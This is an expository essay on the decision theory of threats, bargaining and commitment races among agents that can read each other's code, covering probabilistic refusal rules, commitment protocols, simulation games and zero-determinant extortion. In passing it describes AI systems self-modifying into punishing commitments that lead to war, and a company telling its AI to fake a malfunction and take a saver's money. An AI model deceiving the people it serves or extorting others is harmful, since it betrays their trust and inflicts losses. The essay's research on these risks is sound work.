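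The responder may itself be making a threat. It gives up 4 when it refuses an offer of 4, so its policy counts as a threat under the cost test from the first section, and a proposer that ignored all threats would still offer 1. Defenders of the rule answer that the responder is asking for no more than its fair share, whereas a responder that refuses anything below 9 is trying to extort. This answer needs a standard of fairness, which the payoffs alone don't supply. In the threat game, the natural standard is the outcome with no demand, which gives both players 0. Bargaining theorists disagree about how to compute a fair share in harder cases.

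### Honest disagreement about what is fair

The rule began as a way to handle disagreements of this kind. In Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), two agents that know each other's source code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, mutual cooperation gives each agent 12 and mutual defection gives each 8. Suppose the first agent reads in the second's code that the second will cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided the first cooperates in all four. Accepting would give the first agent 9 and the second 14. The first would do better than the 8 it gets from mutual defection, but an agent known to accept such an offer would never get a better one.

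Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. An agent that considers payoffs of (12, 12) fair should refuse (11, 13) but may accept (10, 11), because the other side gains nothing by insisting on it. This rule involved no randomness, but a commenter suggested accepting (11, 13) with probability 0.8 and otherwise defecting throughout, which gives the other side exactly 12 on average and the agent 10.4. Another reader objected that the other side then loses nothing by making the unfair demand. A slightly lower probability fixes this, and Yudkowsky's later rule includes that correction.

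*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turned the 2013 idea into a formal procedure. Each player specifies the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and the procedure picks one that is acceptable to everyone, such that no other acceptable outcome is better for all of them. In one example, full cooperation would give each player 1, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each player caps the other's payoff at 0.8 and lowers that cap by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, which is almost a quarter less than full cooperation would give them but much more than the 0 they would get by defecting.

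In the ultimatum game, the players lose part of the total when they disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer believes it deserves 6 out of 10, perhaps because it did more of the work, while the responder believes in an even split. If the proposer always offers 4, the responder accepts with probability 5/6. The proposer then expects 5 and the responder 3.33, so together they lose an average of 1.67. They lose 2.86 if the proposer thinks it deserves 7, and 4.44 if it thinks it deserves 9. These figures leave out the slight extra chance of refusal that makes unfair demands strictly unprofitable. If the responder always refused offers below 5, they would lose all 10 each time.

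They can do better if the proposer follows the rule too. The proposer thinks the responder deserves only 4, so it considers the demand for 5 unfair. It can offer 5 with probability 0.4 and 4 the rest of the time. The responder then expects 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3.33 = 4, so it gains nothing from demanding more than the proposer considers fair. The proposer still expects 5. Together they lose 1, which is the amount by which their combined claims exceed 10.

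Stuart Armstrong had proposed this result, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share, in response to Yudkowsky's 2013 post. It is the best outcome available if neither side will let the other have more. One commenter pointed out that if a player's payoff doesn't depend on how much it grants the other, a spiteful player can grant less without losing anything. Yudkowsky's rule adds a small penalty for unfair demands, so that granting less also lowers the spiteful player's own payoff. The penalty leaves the players with slightly less than Armstrong's solution would, but some loss seems hard to avoid. Yudkowsky devised the rule after Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste while giving the other side no reason to lie about its preferences.

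### When the demand comes anyway

A policy of never giving in deters a well-informed threatener as well as refusing with a chosen probability does. The two policies lead to different results only if a demand arrives anyway, because of honest disagreement, a misreading of the target's code, or a threatener that doesn't respond to the target's policy. The target's average losses in the threat game, with the refusal probability at the minimum for each demand, are as follows.

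| Demand | Target always pays | Target follows the rule | Target never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.9 | 8 |

For the usual demand of 4, the rule saves only 0.8. The threatener loses so little from a refusal here that the target has to refuse most of the time.

The savings are much larger if a refusal would badly hurt both sides. By 2024 the rule had developed into a general method for such cases. The target works out what the other side would get from a fair outcome, and gives in just rarely enough that making a demand earns the other side less. If a successful demand gives the other side G, a fair outcome gives it F and a refusal costs it c, the target should refuse with probability above

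(G − F) / (G + c).

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Both get −100 if they crash and 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a fair coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each on average. If one driver commits to keep going, the other can swerve with 97% probability. The committed driver then expects 1.85, which is less than the coin toss offers. The other driver loses about 4 on average, but would lose 100 by never swerving.

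Some defenders of the rule conclude that intelligent agents would almost never threaten each other. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also expects such agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident. The table shows one reason for caution: if the threatener loses little by hurting the target, then whenever deterrence fails, following the rule leaves the target almost as badly off as stubborn refusal would.

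### What the target has to know

To apply the rule, a target must know what the threatener stands to gain and lose, and reading a program doesn't necessarily reveal this. Punisher's code shows what it will do after a refusal, but not how much its author loses by carrying out the harm. Suppose the author would really lose 1 but convinces the target that the loss is 4. The target then thinks refusing half the time is enough, and the author gains 1.5 per threat on average.

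The same problem arises in trade. Shlomi, discussing the rule online, imagines a fair deal that would give each party 10 and an offer that would give the other trader 15 and the agent 4. The agent should accept with a probability just under 2/3. But if the other trader can convince the agent that it would get only 12, the agent will accept with probability 5/6, and the trader will gain 12.5 on average, more than the fair 10. Yudkowsky adds that the agent must consider the other side's alternatives. Selling a buyer half as many paperclips on worse terms does not make the buyer's unfair demand unprofitable if the buyer can get the rest from another seller.

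A target that is unsure of the payoffs can assume the smallest plausible loss to the threatener from carrying out the threat, and a target that knows nothing about them can refuse every time. Refusing too rarely invites threats, whereas refusing too often does no damage until a threat arrives. But uncertainty about payoffs is common, and a target that always refuses loses the rule's advantage over never giving in.

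Critics also worry that the losses will grow when agents negotiate over many things at once. Suppose a treaty has ten clauses, and refusing any one of them sinks the whole treaty. The proposer thinks each clause is fair, but the responder thinks each splits the value 6 to 4 in the proposer's favor. If the responder draws separately for each clause, the treaty is accepted with probability (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. The responder should instead draw once for the whole treaty, which raises the probability to 5/6. However, the parties then have to agree on the clauses' relative value, which gives them more to disagree about. If the responder thinks the treaty gives the proposer nine tenths of the value, it will accept with probability only 5/9, even if the proposer is sincere.

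### Learning from refusals

One remedy is for agents to learn from refusals and move towards a shared idea of fairness, as people who play together repeatedly seem to do, but this can make the responder exploitable again. Under the rule, a proposer that offers 4 expects just under 5 each time, so it loses almost nothing. If each refusal makes the responder a little more willing to regard 4 as fair, the proposer can keep offering 4 until the responder always accepts, and then collect 6 from every later game.

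A responder could safely revise its view based on evidence that the proposer's stubbornness can't influence, such as a record of how much work each did. It could also refuse more often than the rule requires, so that stubborn proposers lose more, but sincere ones would then lose more too. One defender of the rule accepts learning among people who know each other but advises against it with strangers, especially if it would lead to an unequal split.

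Second offers cause a related problem. Suppose the proposer opens with an offer of 1 and, if the responder refuses, offers 5. The responder accepts the opening offer with probability 5/9, so the proposer expects about 7.2 and the responder 2.8. The responder can prevent this by treating its refusal as final. But the proposer may have a good reason to come back, such as learning that the goods are worth more than it thought, and a final refusal would then prevent a fair trade. The responder could instead refuse every early offer and randomize only over the last one. It would need to know which offer is last, which may be possible if it can read the proposer's code.

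### Odds that can be checked and a draw that cannot be foreseen

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how an employee at a financial technology company tried to use the rule at work. Before his annual review, he told his boss he would stay with a probability of 100% if he got the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss did not see the roll. The employee had offered to fix the random number in advance with a hash, a digital fingerprint that would commit him to the number without revealing it, but the company didn't think that was necessary.

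Such a precaution is more important between a threatener and a target. Once the threat has arrived, a target that has drawn "refuse" would lose 4 less by ignoring the draw. The threatener therefore has reason to doubt the published probability unless it can verify that the program will follow it. The easiest way to verify this is to read the probability in the code. A threatener that can only run the program would need thousands of runs to tell a refusal rate of 81% from one of 79%.

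However, the threatener must not be able to predict the draw itself. If the target's code contains the starting value of its random number generator, the threatener can calculate the result and make its demand only when the target will pay. With a refusal rate of 81%, the target will pay 19% of the time, so the threatener earns 0.76 on average and never has to carry out a threat.

Both sides can contribute to the draw to prevent this. The target publishes the hash of a secret number, the threatener commits to its program and then supplies its own number, and the two numbers together determine whether the target pays. Neither side can choose the result, and the threatener can check the target's number against the hash afterwards. The threatener must commit to its program after it has read the odds but before it can learn the result.

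A threatener may refuse to follow that order. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer that responds to the published odds by saying it had already locked in an offer of a fifth of the money, before it knew whom it would be playing. The odds can no longer influence that offer. Under the rule, the responder still accepts with a probability just under 5/8, because always accepting locked-in offers would give every proposer a reason to lock one in first.

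## Racing to commit first

If an agent can put its offer beyond the influence of any responder's policy by locking it in early, every agent has a reason to lock in its offer before the others do.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have 10 to divide. Each can hold back or commit to taking 7. If both hold back, they split the 10 evenly. If only one commits, the other settles for 3, because it would otherwise get nothing. If both commit, their demands add up to 14 and neither gets anything.

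| | Bob holds back | Bob commits to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice holds back** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Alice commits to 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

If Bob knows that Alice will read his code before she decides, he commits to 7 and she settles for 3. If she commits to 7 without reading his code and he reads hers, she gets 7 and he gets 3. Reading first therefore puts her at a disadvantage here, although it would protect her from a clash.

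The game has two equilibria in which one agent commits and the other holds back, but the payoffs don't determine which agent commits. If they choose without seeing each other's choices, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is a random one. If each commits with probability p, holding back is worth 5(1 − p) + 3p and committing is worth 7(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 0.4. Alice and Bob then clash 16% of the time, and each expects 4.2, which is 0.8 less than if neither could commit.

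Larger demands make this worse. If the only available commitment is to take x, each agent commits with probability (x − 5)/5.

| Size of the demand | Probability that each commits | Chance of a clash | Each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 64% | 1.8 |

The threat game contains the same race, but with uneven stakes. By the same arithmetic as before, a threatener should submit Punisher without reading the target's code if it thinks there is more than a one-fifth chance that the target can still adapt. A target should commit to refusing without reading the threatener's code only if it thinks there is more than a one-half chance that the threatener can still adapt. Both conditions can hold at once, in which case both agents commit and the payoffs are (−1, −8).

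### Thinking as a way of looking

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, described the general problem, which he says people had been discussing since 2009. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two such agents interact, the one that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

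Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the other agent by the time it commits, not on clock time. Suppose Bob has published nothing, but Alice works out from his situation that he will probably commit to 7. Her best reply is to settle for 3, just as if she had read his commitment. If Bob expects her to reason this way, he can safely commit to 7. Alice would have done better to commit before thinking about Bob, and Bob has the same reason to cut his own thinking short.

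Agents that commit this early do so in ignorance. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair division, so each regards some of the other's reasonable requests as bullying. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. A small disagreement is enough to cause this. If Alice and Bob have 10 to divide, and Alice has committed to taking 6 and Bob to taking 5, they lose all of it because their demands exceed the total by 1.

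One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh the benefit of thinking further against the benefit of committing early, and that the latter would lead them to commit sooner than is good for them collectively. Even if they were wiser than people, they might still make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

Another objection is that people rarely threaten each other or fight destructive battles, so perhaps AI systems won't either. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could permanently commit itself by altering its code, which people can't do, and could prove its commitment more easily than a person could. Some systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and a reputation for standing firm may matter less to them. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her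 candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have truly committed herself to doing it. He doesn't claim that disaster is likely, or even to be certain that the problem is big.

### Economists' models of the race

Schelling described bargaining as a struggle to commit, and Crawford (1982) turned the idea into a formal model. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. Crawford found that the players may fail to agree, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when large losses from backing down are unlikely.

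In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) changes one payoff in the model. Backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole sum, and the high cost occurs with probability q. If both players back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of the remainder. For a sum of 10, there is always an equilibrium in which each player demands 5(1 + q) and backs down if it can. With q at 0.4, each demands 7 and they clash 16% of the time, as Alice and Bob do. The players no longer randomize, because chance decides which of them can back down.

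An even split cannot last in this model when q is below one half. Suppose q is 0.4 and both players demand 5, and Alice then raises her demand to 7.5.

| Who can back down | Probability | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.36 | 6.25 |
| Only Bob | 0.24 | 7.5 |
| Only Alice | 0.24 | 5 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0 |

Alice now expects 5.25, so she gains by asking for more even though she risks losing everything.

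In Crawford's model, players hide their costs from each other. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, showed that rational players can fail to agree even when each knows everything about the other. In their model, either player can irrevocably commit to any share at a low cost. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 argument for why nobody makes a moderate demand. The split of 10, with a commitment cost of 0.1, illustrates the argument.

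1. Committing to 5 or less is pointless. A player that stays flexible gets at least as much and saves the cost.
2. So any commitment the other player makes will be to more than 5, and it will clash with any commitment of one's own. Committing pays only against a flexible opponent.
3. A flexible opponent accepts any demand, so one may as well demand everything. Committing to 7 earns 6.9 against such an opponent. Demanding all 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise staying flexible earns 8.43 on average, and also does slightly better against a committed opponent.

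Each player is left with two choices, staying flexible or demanding everything. In two of the three equilibria, one player takes all 10. In the third, each player demands everything with probability 0.98, so they clash 96% of the time and each has an expected payoff of only 0.1. As the cost of committing falls towards zero, a clash in this equilibrium becomes almost certain. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one party has authority over the other.

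Even that alternative disappears if commitments sometimes fail. In the 2008 paper, each attempt to commit holds with a fixed probability, and both players always demand everything. A player facing such a demand gets nothing if the other's commitment holds, whatever it does, but may win the whole sum by trying to commit if the other's commitment fails. If each attempt holds with probability 0.9, the players clash 81% of the time. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, reviews this century's research on bargainers who know each other's payoffs. He considers its key finding to be that costly and unreliable commitments can make waste unavoidable.

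Dutta's own results are more hopeful. He lets the cost of backing down take any value from zero to more than the whole sum, and both players learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. If they face the same cost and don't randomize their demands, they always agree. They also agree if their costs are independent and tend to be high enough. This is because a player who demands more leaves less for the other to accept, which makes the other less willing to back down. The greedier player then usually has to give way, so each wants to demand a little less than the other. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, by contrast, a commitment is equally likely to hold whatever its size.

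A program that nobody can alter fits Ellingsen and Miettinen's model better, because its demand is just as firm at 10 as at 6. Dutta's model is the better fit if the program's owner can still intervene by taking some loss, and would be more tempted to do so when the other side offers more.

Repeated dealings can also moderate demands. In Pei's main model, two players bargain over a new sum in every period. If both stay flexible, they divide it as they did the last time they agreed, so a player that gives way once sets a precedent. Pei constructs equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs commit to exactly half in almost every period. If one stayed flexible to save the cost, the other would be tempted to take everything and set a new precedent. The model also has equilibria in which, after one player has taken everything, both nearly always demand it all. Dutta's later paper,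 *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, finds that familiar bargainers, modelled as avoiding outcomes that both would want to renegotiate, agree immediately, but neither this result nor Pei's is much help to strangers who meet once.

### Do policy-level agents escape the race?

Defenders of policy-level decision theories say that an agent that follows one has no reason to race to commit first. If Alice reads that Bob has committed to 7, she can respond as she would have wanted to beforehand. For example, she can follow Yudkowsky's rule and accept 3 with a probability just under 5/7, so that Bob would have done better not to commit. At worst, she can ignore what she read and act as if she hadn't read it. Knowing more can hurt her only if someone punishes her just for knowing it, and anyone who did that would end up worse off.

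Critics agree that a policy-level agent need not avoid information, but they think the race moves to the choice of policy. Alice has to decide which of her actions will depend on what she learns about Bob. Letting her action depend on his allows her to adapt to him, but it also allows him to steer her. She can prevent this by ignoring his action, but then she will clash with him if he has committed too. No rule settles this for every case. The best policy depends on her prior, the probabilities she starts with, and she has to choose before she has learned enough to check whether that prior is any good.

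Suppose Alice and Bob each start out believing that the other will commit to 7 with probability 0.3. Committing then has an expected value of 4.9, and holding back 4.4. Both therefore commit and get nothing, even though each chose the best policy given their prior.

Alice could reduce the conflict by accepting 3 with a probability just under 5/7, but that policy also makes sense only if she expects Bob to respond by lowering his demand. He might instead have a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his own. The critics see no reason to expect intelligent agents to start with priors that rule this out.

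Alice could try to learn everything first and then decide which information to use, but the critics say this only repeats the problem. If her decision depends on what she has learned, Bob can exploit that dependence, and if it doesn't, she made the decision before learning anything.

One defender proposes a compromise in which an agent responds freely to the results of its own calculations but treats observations as a policy-level agent would. Thinking clearly would then never be a disadvantage by the agent's own standards. But Alice can discover what a program will do by calculation alone, because it is a mathematical fact, like the trillionth digit of pi. So an agent that committed before calculating can still exploit one that adapts to whatever it calculates. The compromise works if everyone adopts it, but the critics doubt that everyone will.

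Defenders also expect very intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate that people have not thought of. The critics reply that greater intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays the same. A Go program that keeps improving will eventually beat any human, but beating a copy of itself will not get any easier. Similarly, cleverer agents are better both at reaching agreements and at finding ways to get slightly more than their share.

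Coordination is still possible. Two agents that both think a cooperative procedure such as FairBot's is likely to succeed will do the reasoning it requires and reach agreement. But an agent that thinks this reasoning might expose it to exploitation may commit before doing it. The critics are right that two agents that each choose the best policy by their own priors may still end up with incompatible policies. How often that would happen depends on the agents' actual priors, which neither side has evidence about. Some critics expect most reasoning about other agents to be safe, and worry mainly about agents that commit early, while their beliefs are still poorly founded.

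### Commitments that stay open to learning

An agent might avoid the worst mistakes by committing to less. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides an interaction into two phases. In the first, each agent can add constraints to its program one at a time, learn about the other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing new abilities. In the second, the agents' programs report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. An agent can therefore rule out some outcomes early and choose its complete program much later.

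For example, Alice could commit never to accept less than 4 of the 10 and leave everything else open. If Bob reads this in time, he has no reason to commit to 7, because she would refuse the remaining 3. He could still get 6. If he makes the same commitment, they can settle on any division that gives each of them at least 4. If both insisted on at least 5, they could only split evenly, and if one insisted on at least 6 and the other on at least 5, no division would satisfy both. An agent that fixes less in advance is less likely to clash with the other, but it also has weaker protection.

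Partial commitments need not specify an amount. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI system could hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or that its developers could write strong norms of impartiality into a specification that others can audit. A program can also make its demands conditional. In one of his examples, the program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half.

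Agents can also race to commit in the early phase. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove her commitment to it. In the meantime, Bob may commit to a high demand to influence her. She can discourage this by closing the channel through which she would learn of his commitment and showing him that she has done so. But Bob can close his channel too, and each may then commit to something the other would have wanted to know about. DiGiovanni's model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information, but not that they reach an equilibrium.

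Under a related proposal, an agent commits to a way of judging policies and revises its policy when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. With this approach, Kokotajlo's two AI systems could have reconsidered when they discovered that more than one formula for fairness exists. But Bob may commit to 7 because he hopes Alice will treat his commitment as a reason to revise her policy. The proposal therefore assumes that an agent can tell a real discovery from an attempt to influence it. Critics add that the agent must still judge, from its early beliefs, which commitments are safe to make.

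### The boomerang protocol

Another approach, the boomerang protocol, delays when commitments become binding. Its name comes from a game of Chicken in which a steering wheel thrown out of the window flies back once, giving the driver a last chance to catch it. The agents register their commitments with a shared system that timestamps each one. The system could be an international body or a blockchain such as Ethereum, and it enforces three basic rules.

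- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, at its "freeze time". Nobody can shorten the delay, since agents would then race to end it early.
- Before the freeze time, each agent decides whether to keep or withdraw its commitment and submits a hash of that decision. It reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision too early may cancel the commitment, so an agent has good reason to keep it secret.
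- An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other's freeze time comes first.

Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice registers a commitment to 7 after one second, and Bob, who hasn't seen it, registers the same commitment a second later. Without the protocol they would both get nothing, but the delay gives them almost a minute to notice that their commitments conflict. Alice submits "keep". Bob's freeze time is later, so he can submit "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". She gets 7 and he gets 3.

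A fourth rule lets the agents improve on the result of a hasty commitment. Bob may let Alice's decision depend on a commitment he makes later, if she agrees. In the protocol's example, Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, and Bob can swerve only by driving into shrubs and ruining his car's paint. That would give Alice 10 and Bob −20. He instead proposes that they both stop, and that he declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. She then gets 11 and he gets −1. The offer is safe for him because it takes effect only if she withdraws her commitment to keep driving.

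The protocol assumes that agents can't make equally credible commitments elsewhere, which its author considers the hardest condition to meet. If most agents used the same system, they could penalize anyone who went around it. Bob could also undermine the protocol by keeping his commitment regardless, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Or he could announce his decision openly and pay a trusted third party to submit the hash, which would make the decision credible before the freeze time. If Alice can read the program that will make Bob's decision, she may be able to work out what he will decide, however well he hides the hash.

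The protocol also preserves the advantage of going first. Alice gets 7 because she registered one second earlier, so agents still have a reason to register as soon as they can. In the threat game, a threatener that registers Punisher just before the target registers Refuser can keep its commitment, and the target's safe reply is to withdraw Refuser and pay. Both agents avoid the (−1, −8) outcome, but the threatener gets 4 because it registered first.

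## Facing a more capable counterpart

An agent that fails to commit first may still be able to read the other agent's code better, punish with less loss to itself, or take what it wants by force without asking. The last two advantages weaken the position of a target that intends to refuse. The effects of reading code better are less predictable, and can even harm the agent that has this advantage.

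### Paying to simulate the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player, the reader, can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. The reader then learns exactly what the other player will do, including the outcome of any random draw, and chooses its best reply. The other player can't tell whether the reader has simulated it.

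In the paper's main example, a saver has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI system manage it. If the system cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which the saver and the company share equally. But the company may have told the system to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The saver expects this and keeps the money in the bank, so nobody gains.

Now suppose the company lets the saver simulate the system for $7,000. This creates an equilibrium in which the company cheats 7% of the time. The saver simulates the system first with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. Neither side can do better:

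- Trusting blindly gives the saver an average of 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250. Simulating first gives 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250.
- Honesty gives the company $25,000. Cheating gives it $150,000 one time in six, which also averages $25,000.

Both sides do better than before, although it is still an equilibrium for the saver to expect cheating and walk away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the only obstacle to cooperation is that the reader doesn't trust the player it can simulate, simulation that takes few resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. Their result leaves aside games with tied payoffs.

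Lowering the cost of simulation from $7,000 to $3,500 cuts the company's rate of cheating from 7% to 3.5%, but the saver doesn't simulate any more often. The saver has to simulate just often enough to leave the company indifferent between honesty and cheating, and that rate depends on the company's payoffs, which haven't changed. Above $20,000, simulation costs the saver more than the deal is worth.

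Another of the paper's games shows how simulation can harm both players. A founder invites a partner to join a startup that will earn each of them 100. The partner will keep the money in an account with a four-letter password. If the founder guesses the password, the founder gets 200 and the partner gets −10. A wrong guess sends the founder to jail, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so the founder doesn't guess and the partner can safely join. But a founder who can easily simulate the partner's choice of password will steal the money. The partner expects this and declines, so neither earns the 100.

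### Why the better reader may lose

In a third example, simulation harms only the reader. The table lists the reader's payoff first.

| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Reader chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses left, which is better for it whatever the reader does. The reader answers with down and gets 2. But the other player chooses right if it knows the reader will simulate it. The reader then does best by choosing up, which gives the reader 1 and the other player 2. This outcome is a second equilibrium if simulation is free, and the only equilibrium if someone pays the reader to simulate.

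In economics, a Stackelberg leader is a player that commits first, while the other watches and adapts. A player that always reads the other's code before choosing makes the other player the leader. In the four-program table from the first section, if the threatener always reads first, the target submits Refuser and both get 0. If the target always reads first, the threatener submits Punisher and gets 4.

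The target loses this protection if reading is optional and lowers the threatener's payoff, because Refuser is certain to deter the threatener only if the threatener is certain to read it. A threatener that expects Payer won't give up 0.1 to check, so extortion is still an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the threatener reads half the time and otherwise submits Punisher without reading, while the target submits Payer 90% of the time. The expected payoffs are then 3.5 for the threatener and −4 for the target.

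(This treats the choice of program as the player's action. In the original threat game, simulation would change nothing, because Kovařík and colleagues assume that the reader never carries out a threat at a loss to itself.)

### Agent simulates predictor

An agent may also be unable to avoid knowing what the other will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game that Slepnev devised in 2011. A human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The machine follows a version of updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that the machine is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The machine predicts this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater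 predictive power can leave an agent worse off.

The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the agent can work out what the predictor has done. Whatever the agent finds, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A predictor with less computing power can still use a general argument to predict that the agent will take both, and leave the opaque box empty. Decision theorists call this case "agent simulates predictor".

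The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* compares two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. They use two systems of axioms, ordinary arithmetic and set theory, which is stronger and can prove that the theorems of arithmetic are true. In both versions, the agent looks for a proof that one of its actions will earn it $1,001,000, the most it could get, and then tries smaller amounts in turn.

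In the version where the agent succeeds, the predictor searches all proofs in arithmetic, while the agent searches only short proofs in set theory. The agent can't complete the predictor's search, but it can prove that the predictor will predict its choice correctly. So it proves that taking one box will earn it $1,000,000 and takes one box.

In the other version, the agent and the predictor swap methods. The agent can now run the predictor's whole search and find out whether the box is full. If the box were full, the agent would prove that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000 and take both. The predictor can prove this too, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. One commenter notes that the agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right. Either way, the extra computing power hurts the agent only because its action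 depends on what it finds.

A stronger reader can respond by committing to a policy before using what it has read. In Slepnev's game, the machine could follow Yudkowsky's rule and answer 9 by writing 1 with probability just under 5/9 and otherwise writing 2, so that the human would do better to write 5. This works only if the human knows the policy, so a machine too complicated for the human to read needs to put its policy in a short rule that the human can check and that the rest of its code can't override. In Newcomb's problem, the stronger agent can likewise stop calculating early enough to remain predictable.

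### A threatener with an old copy

An agent that is better at reading code may also have obtained its target's code before the target could protect itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" scenario, a researcher steals the original code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system can modify itself after the theft but before he decides whether to release the virus.

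A system that follows causal decision theory won't commit to refusing, because nothing it does now can change a prediction based on the old copy. If it expects the threat to come anyway, a commitment to refuse would cost it another $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to stop anyone from giving it such a commitment.

A system that follows updateless decision theory reasons that the old copy will face the same choice and decide the same way, so it commits to refusing. The researcher predicts this from the stolen code and doesn't release the virus. A new commitment can't protect a target from someone who reads its earlier code unless that code would have led the target to make the commitment.

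### Extortion in repeated play

In a repeated game, one player can extort another without reading its code. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how to do this in a Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

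One of their strategies ensures that, over a long game, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round.

| Previous round | Extortioner now cooperates with probability | Change from previous round | (Extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
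| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change in each row is 1/26 of the number in the last column. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes must average zero. The numbers in the last column must then average zero too, whatever the opponent does. If s is the extortioner's average payoff and t the opponent's, this means

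s − 1 = 3(t − 1).

Press and Dyson derive the relation by setting the determinant of a matrix to zero, so they call these "zero-determinant" strategies. They also prove that an opponent gains nothing by remembering more rounds than the extortioner.

If the opponent always defects, both players get 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of all rounds, which gives the opponent 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73, the most either can get under this strategy. An opponent that adjusts its play only to raise its own score will therefore learn to cooperate fully, although the extortioner gains more from this than the opponent does. Press and Dyson did not prove that gradual adjustment always leads to full cooperation, but it did in every simulation they ran.

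Raising the factor above 3 increases the extortioner's best score only a little. At a factor of 5, the extortioner can score at most 3.94 and the opponent 1.59. As the factor grows without limit, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but the opponent's approaches 1, so the opponent loses its reason to cooperate.

An opponent that understands the strategy faces an ultimatum. It can accept a payoff of 1.91, or cooperate less to hold out for a lower extortion factor. The extortioner loses 3 for each unit the opponent gives up, so it has a strong reason to relent if it is still watching. If it has fixed its strategy and stopped watching, which Press and Dyson call going to lunch, resistance only hurts both players. An opponent that could read the extortioner's code could check which case it faces.

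The opponent can fix its own strategy instead. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns most by offering an even split. Some are generous zero-determinant strategies. For example, an opponent can ensure that its score falls short of 3 by twice as much as the extortioner's does. The next table lists the extortioner's score first.

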